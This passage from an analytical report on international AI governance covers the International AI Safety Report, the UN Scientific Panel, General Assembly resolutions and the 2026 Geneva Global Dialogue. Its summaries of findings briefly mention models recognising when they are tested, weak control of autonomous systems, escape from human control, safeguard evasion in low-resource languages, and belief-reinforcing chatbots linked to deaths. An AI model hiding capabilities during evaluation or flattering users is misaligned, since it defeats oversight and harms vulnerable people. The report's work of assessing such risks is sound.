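However, the panel is no more representative than those summits were. Only three of the panel's 29 countries in 2026 are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). The Advisory Body had warned that gaps in representation could affect how scientific assessments are scoped, funded and carried out. Researchers in the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI argue more specifically that safety research concentrates on the most capable models and overlooks the conditions in which people use AI. For example, users can more easily get around a model's safeguards in languages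 with little training data. The network plans to publish its own safety report in time for the 2027 summit, according to the Global Network Initiative.

The Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. At the New Delhi session, Alondra Nelson, one of its senior advisers, defended this as a way of establishing what is known. Bengio suggested that scientists could also set out policy options and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would help governments with few scientific staff, but deciding which options to include would require political judgement and might make some governments less willing to take part.

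### What the three editions found

The interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, with contributions from 75 experts. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) reported that experts disagreed widely about the future of AI. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The report also found that all the technical methods for reducing risk had limitations, and that researchers had very little ability to explain why a model produced a given output.

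The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and involved 96 experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and the environment. Capabilities had grown quickly, and many companies were investing in AI agents. One of the report's main conclusions was that policymakers would often have to weigh risks before much evidence existed.

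After the edition's writing period ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. He added a note that readers should take the results into account. The team published two shorter updates before the next full edition.

That edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Its main findings were:

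- **Capabilities:** leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.
- **Misuse:** criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks. Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices to make biological weapons.
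- **Testing:** models more often distinguished tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.
- **Loss of control:** the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas.
- **Work:** there was no visible effect on total employment, but demand for early-career workers showed signs of falling in some occupations, such as writing.
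- **Access:** at least 700 million people used leading systems every week, while adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

The writers used evidence published before December 2025. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so the half-hour figure is already out of date.

### Why the United States withheld its backing

Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was the American member of the 2025 panel. The 2026 panel has no American nominee, and the United States is the only country to have dropped out between the two editions. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

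Two explanations are possible, but neither is established. The first is a general retreat from international commitments, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. But it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a few weeks after the Safety Report came out, so it was not refusing every international text on AI. The second is that officials objected to the findings. This would fit the hostility to regulation that Vance expressed in Paris, but the Safety Report recommends no regulation, and the government has not publicly identified a finding it disputes.

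The practical effect has been small. American academics still wrote for and advised on the 2026 edition, and the largest American developers still reviewed it. The political loss is greater, because the government with the most influence over those developers no longer endorses a shared account of the risks.

### Shared members and a division of subjects

Six of the Advisory Body's 39 members also contributed to the 2024 and 2025 editions of the Safety Report. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, was the UN's nominee on the report's advisory panel. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony was Japan's, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was China's. Nelson, Andreas Krause and Marietje Schaake were senior advisers. All except Krause continued in 2026, when James Manyika, the Advisory Body's co-chair, was an informal reviewer. They could carry ideas between the two efforts,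 but none of them was on the report's writing team.

The Advisory Body wanted a more formal connection and recommended that a UN panel build on the Safety Report, though it had seen only the interim edition. It intended the panel's subject to be broader than the report's, including AI's opportunities in fields such as health, energy and agriculture. It also thought the UN could provide a "safe harbour" in which researchers from countries and companies that did not otherwise cooperate could exchange ideas.

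The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left these subjects out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the new UN Scientific Panel. This reduces duplication, but makes the UN panel's coverage more important to the countries missing from the early summits. The Advisory Body, for instance, had listed discrimination against marginalised groups as a neglected subject.

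## The General Assembly resolutions and the UN bodies that followed

The General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote, created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, while the Advisory Body was still at work. That September, its members agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. Neither began work until 2026, and by then the US government opposed both.

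### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led negotiations on resolution 78/265, and China led them on resolution 78/311. Neither resolution is binding, and neither covers military AI.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Co-sponsors | 123 | More than 140 |
| Subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | AI capacity in developing countries |
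| Main requests to governments | Support regulation and testing, protect human rights, widen access | Provide finance, training and technology |

The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) encourages member states to test systems before release, let users report incidents and develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. Its firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. Each government can choose its own regulatory approach.

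The Chinese-led text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), favours more financing, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase aimed at planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the resolution's adoption to attack those restrictions.

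The two texts still have much in common. Both open with the same promise to bridge digital divides, and the American-led one lists many ways to help developing countries. Fu called the two texts complementary.

The Advisory Body read the resolutions, with some justification, as a sign that the leading AI powers accepted the UN as a forum. China was not among the 55 original sponsors of the American draft but had joined them by the time it was adopted, and the United States supported China's text in return. No state asked for a vote on either. According to the Milwaukee Independent, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said his government had gone to the Assembly for "a truly global conversation". Fu described the UN as the most inclusive forum available. In both texts the Assembly also looks forward to the Advisory Body's final report, and the US ambassador intended the American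 resolution to complement the Body's work, as Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

Governments had accepted the UN as a place to discuss AI and organise aid, but not as a regulator. The Chinese-led resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in international development cooperation. Agreement on two non-binding resolutions was also weak evidence of how governments would react to a new institution.

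### How the panel and the dialogue changed

World leaders committed to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. But the final report came out only three days before the Compact. In August, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, had already noted that drafts of the Compact included a scientific panel, in line with the interim report. The Advisory Body therefore probably had more influence through its interim report and consultations than through its final report.

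Governments then negotiated the details for eleven months. On 26 August 2025, they adopted resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution differs from the Advisory Body's plan in several ways.

| | Advisory Body's proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's publications | Annual report, quarterly digests on development, ad hoc reports on new risks | Annual summary report, and thematic briefs if the panel sees a need |
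| Dialogue's schedule | Twice a year, with more attention to opportunities at one meeting and to risks at the other | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Governments share them voluntarily | No mention |
| Staff | A new AI office | Existing UN staff and resources, plus voluntary contributions |

A single short meeting has to divide its time between opportunities and risks, which the Advisory Body had hoped to avoid. The omission of incident reports may matter more, because the Advisory Body had suggested them as a stopgap while there was no agency. Governments can still raise incidents as "lessons learned", but nobody is required to prepare for that.

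The resolution also doesn't mention any initiative outside the UN. The Advisory Body had wanted the panel to work with the OECD and GPAI, but the resolution only allows it to consult outside experts informally. Any connection with other initiatives therefore depends on the people who run the two bodies.

The Global Dialogue's subjects combine those of the two 2024 resolutions. They include trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, open models and the compatibility of national rules. The resolution goes slightly beyond discussion by requiring the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether to continue both bodies.

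Developing countries and the EU wanted different things from the negotiations. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, stressed capacity-building and said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility". The EU stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States did not demand a vote on the AI resolution, although it demanded one that day on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

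### The vote of February 2026

Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the Secretary-General's list of 40 panel members. The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote.

According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

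Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and repeated the group's call for international frameworks that would include developing countries fairly. China separately asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Spain answered the American objection more directly, arguing that no state alone can build the governance AI requires. Several American allies, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

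The panel's mandate is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy, so the charge of regulation does not fit it. The Global Dialogue cannot make rules either. The American objection makes more sense as an attempt to stop a process that might lead to rules later, and the planned "common understandings" give that concern some basis. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are on the panel despite the US opposition.

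### Two scientific assessments

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

| | UN Scientific Panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | British government commission, after the agreement at Bletchley |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Risks of general-purpose AI |
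| Selection | The Assembly appoints 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominate advisers to the writers |
| Control of the text | The members, by broad consensus | The writers, under the chair |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The panel is more representative than the Safety Report. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and eight of them are African. Only three African countries have nominees advising the report.

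It also worked fast, publishing a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that:

- more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the Global South lags far behind;
- the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%;
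- the length of some software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months;
- developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems;
- chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs have links to severe mental health incidents, including deaths;
- most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Much of this overlaps with the Safety Report, and so do the panel's findings on cyberattacks and on models that recognise when they are being tested. The panel's main warning to policymakers is that waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late, which closely resembles a conclusion in the Safety Report's 2025 edition. The panel also chose general-purpose AI as its main topic, although its mandate is wider.

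The panel adds material mostly on benefits, rights and power. It describes AI that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and tools that help health workers in local languages. It also covers children's rights and sexual deepfakes, and argues that access to AI does little for a country without the skills, data and institutions to adapt it. Pouget and colleagues recall that an Irish adviser found the tone of the Safety Report's interim edition "excessively negative". Governments that share this view should find the panel's version easier to accept.

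### The case for keeping two reports

Before the panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued for separate assessments on the grounds that no single process could be inclusive, fast and technically deep at once. Involving more governments slows the drafting and makes political compromise more likely, while covering every subject makes an assessment less coherent. Accepting only peer-reviewed research excludes the newest results, many of which companies keep confidential.

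One proposal was for the UN to produce a broad report over several years with close government involvement, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, so that governments would accept the findings. A separate body would publish a narrower annual report on advanced AI, written by independent scientists. The two could share advisers, hold joint events and observe each other's meetings, but too close a link would slow the independent report.

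Governments took only part of this advice. Two reports exist and Bengio connects them, but the UN's report, like the other, is annual and led by scientists. Pouget and colleagues had warned that this design could dilute the content on risk and still miss the political benefits of the UN's membership. The annual schedule still seems right, because they estimate that a climate-style assessment takes five to seven years. One begun in 2025 would appear in 2030 at the earliest, far too late for a technology that changes within months. The drawback is that no government has approved the panel's findings.

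Bengio's double role makes duplication easier to avoid, but it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than agreement between entirely separate groups would be.

### Is the panel independent?

Negotiators disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for 134 developing countries, recalls that his bloc wanted to give governments a limited role in guiding the panel. Richer countries opposed any such role. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

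Oweke also criticises the resolution for not explaining how the panel should adopt its working rules. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides on conflicts of interest and report approval. The British representative raised a similar concern in February 2026, urging the AI panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for handling evidence and disagreement. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian member's close ties to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

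As safeguards, members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. In their report, the members said that they served in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content. Four company employees could not impose their views on a group that works by broad consensus, and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about the newest systems. However, disclosure does not remove a conflict, and the UN General Assembly also encouraged companies to help fund the panel, provided they do so publicly.

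A different criticism concerns the panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention people. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) contrasts this with the OECD's 2019 definition, which referred to "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio thinks the omission hides the developers' responsibility, and he traces it partly to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect.

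The omission is real, but Salvaggio acknowledges that the same report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. His criticism would be stronger if legislators copied the panel's definition into law, as many have done with the OECD's definition.

### Geneva, July 2026

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, far more countries took part than in any of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body surveyed. The United States took part despite its objection,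 but at working level.

The organisers had spent six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that a forum led by governments will give safety less attention than companies, researchers and civil society would like. Governments could rank capacity-building first and still care about safety, because most of them represent countries that buy AI from abroad and can do little about how safe it is without skills and computing power.

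Gill, the UN technology envoy, had described the meeting as a "dialogue of dialogues". Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that officials wanted it to complement existing initiatives, not to centralise them. The phrase also became the title of a 90-minute session on the second afternoon. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the session was meant to reflect on the meeting's discussions and on how different efforts complement one another. In an earlier panel that day, one speaker recalled that important parts of internet governance had developed outside the UN and that the UN had found ways to work with them.

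The Global Dialogue put the Advisory Body's idea of a connector into practice in a limited way. Participants exchanged views, much as members of the OECD's GlobalPolicy.ai platform already did, but many more countries took part. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform" for making existing initiatives more coherent. The summary lists areas of "emerging convergence", such as protecting children and closing gaps in computing power, but does not commit any government to act on them.

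Experts at a discussion that Brookings helped convene later in July disagreed about the result. Some saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the debate too abstract. Participants also noted that the panel has a three-year mandate, but only one more meeting of the Global Dialogue is certain, in New York in May 2027.

### The office, the network, the fund and the data framework

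Governments did not create the AI office. The UN already had an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but according to Oweke, member states were unwilling to make it the panel's secretariat. They instead asked the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN system. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for mandates and for shrinking donor funds, and lobbying governments against rival agencies. The Advisory Body had wanted an office to overcome this kind of rivalry, but the rivalry made governments wary of giving any UN entity much influence over the panel.

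The nearest equivalent to the capacity development network is the UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory that the UN Development Programme built with the ITU and UNESCO. In Geneva, they launched an expanded version that lists training courses and fellowships. UNESCO's representative told the meeting that the UN had 623 initiatives in this field, only 87 of which involved more than one UN entity. The hub can help a ministry find a course, but it does not supply the computing power and training data that the Advisory Body wanted its network to share.

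Resolution 79/325 did not establish the global fund or the data framework. It encourages donors to support the panel and the Global Dialogue and to pay the travel costs of delegates from developing countries, which is a much smaller purpose than financing AI in those countries. In Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

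### Chinese and American alternatives

China and the United States have also built their own partnerships. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a likely headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. China presents it as a way to help countries develop their own AI. Resolution 78/311 has a similar purpose and had almost five times as many sponsors as the agreement had signatories. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined the organization. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments.

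The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, when the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring growth through AI. Participants questioned what Pax Silica offered without a public plan, but noted that many members wanted assurance that they would keep their access to American models.

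Neither partnership prevents a country from taking part in the UN's work. Costa Rica co-led the negotiations on resolution 79/325 with Spain, then joined Pax Silica ten months after its adoption. The UN's greater difficulty is that China and the United States can offer chips, models and investment, while its own fund does not exist. Governments that put capacity first therefore have good reason to take their most important requests to Beijing or Washington. The participants Tanner and colleagues describe also doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much of substance unless the two powers cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving openly released models.
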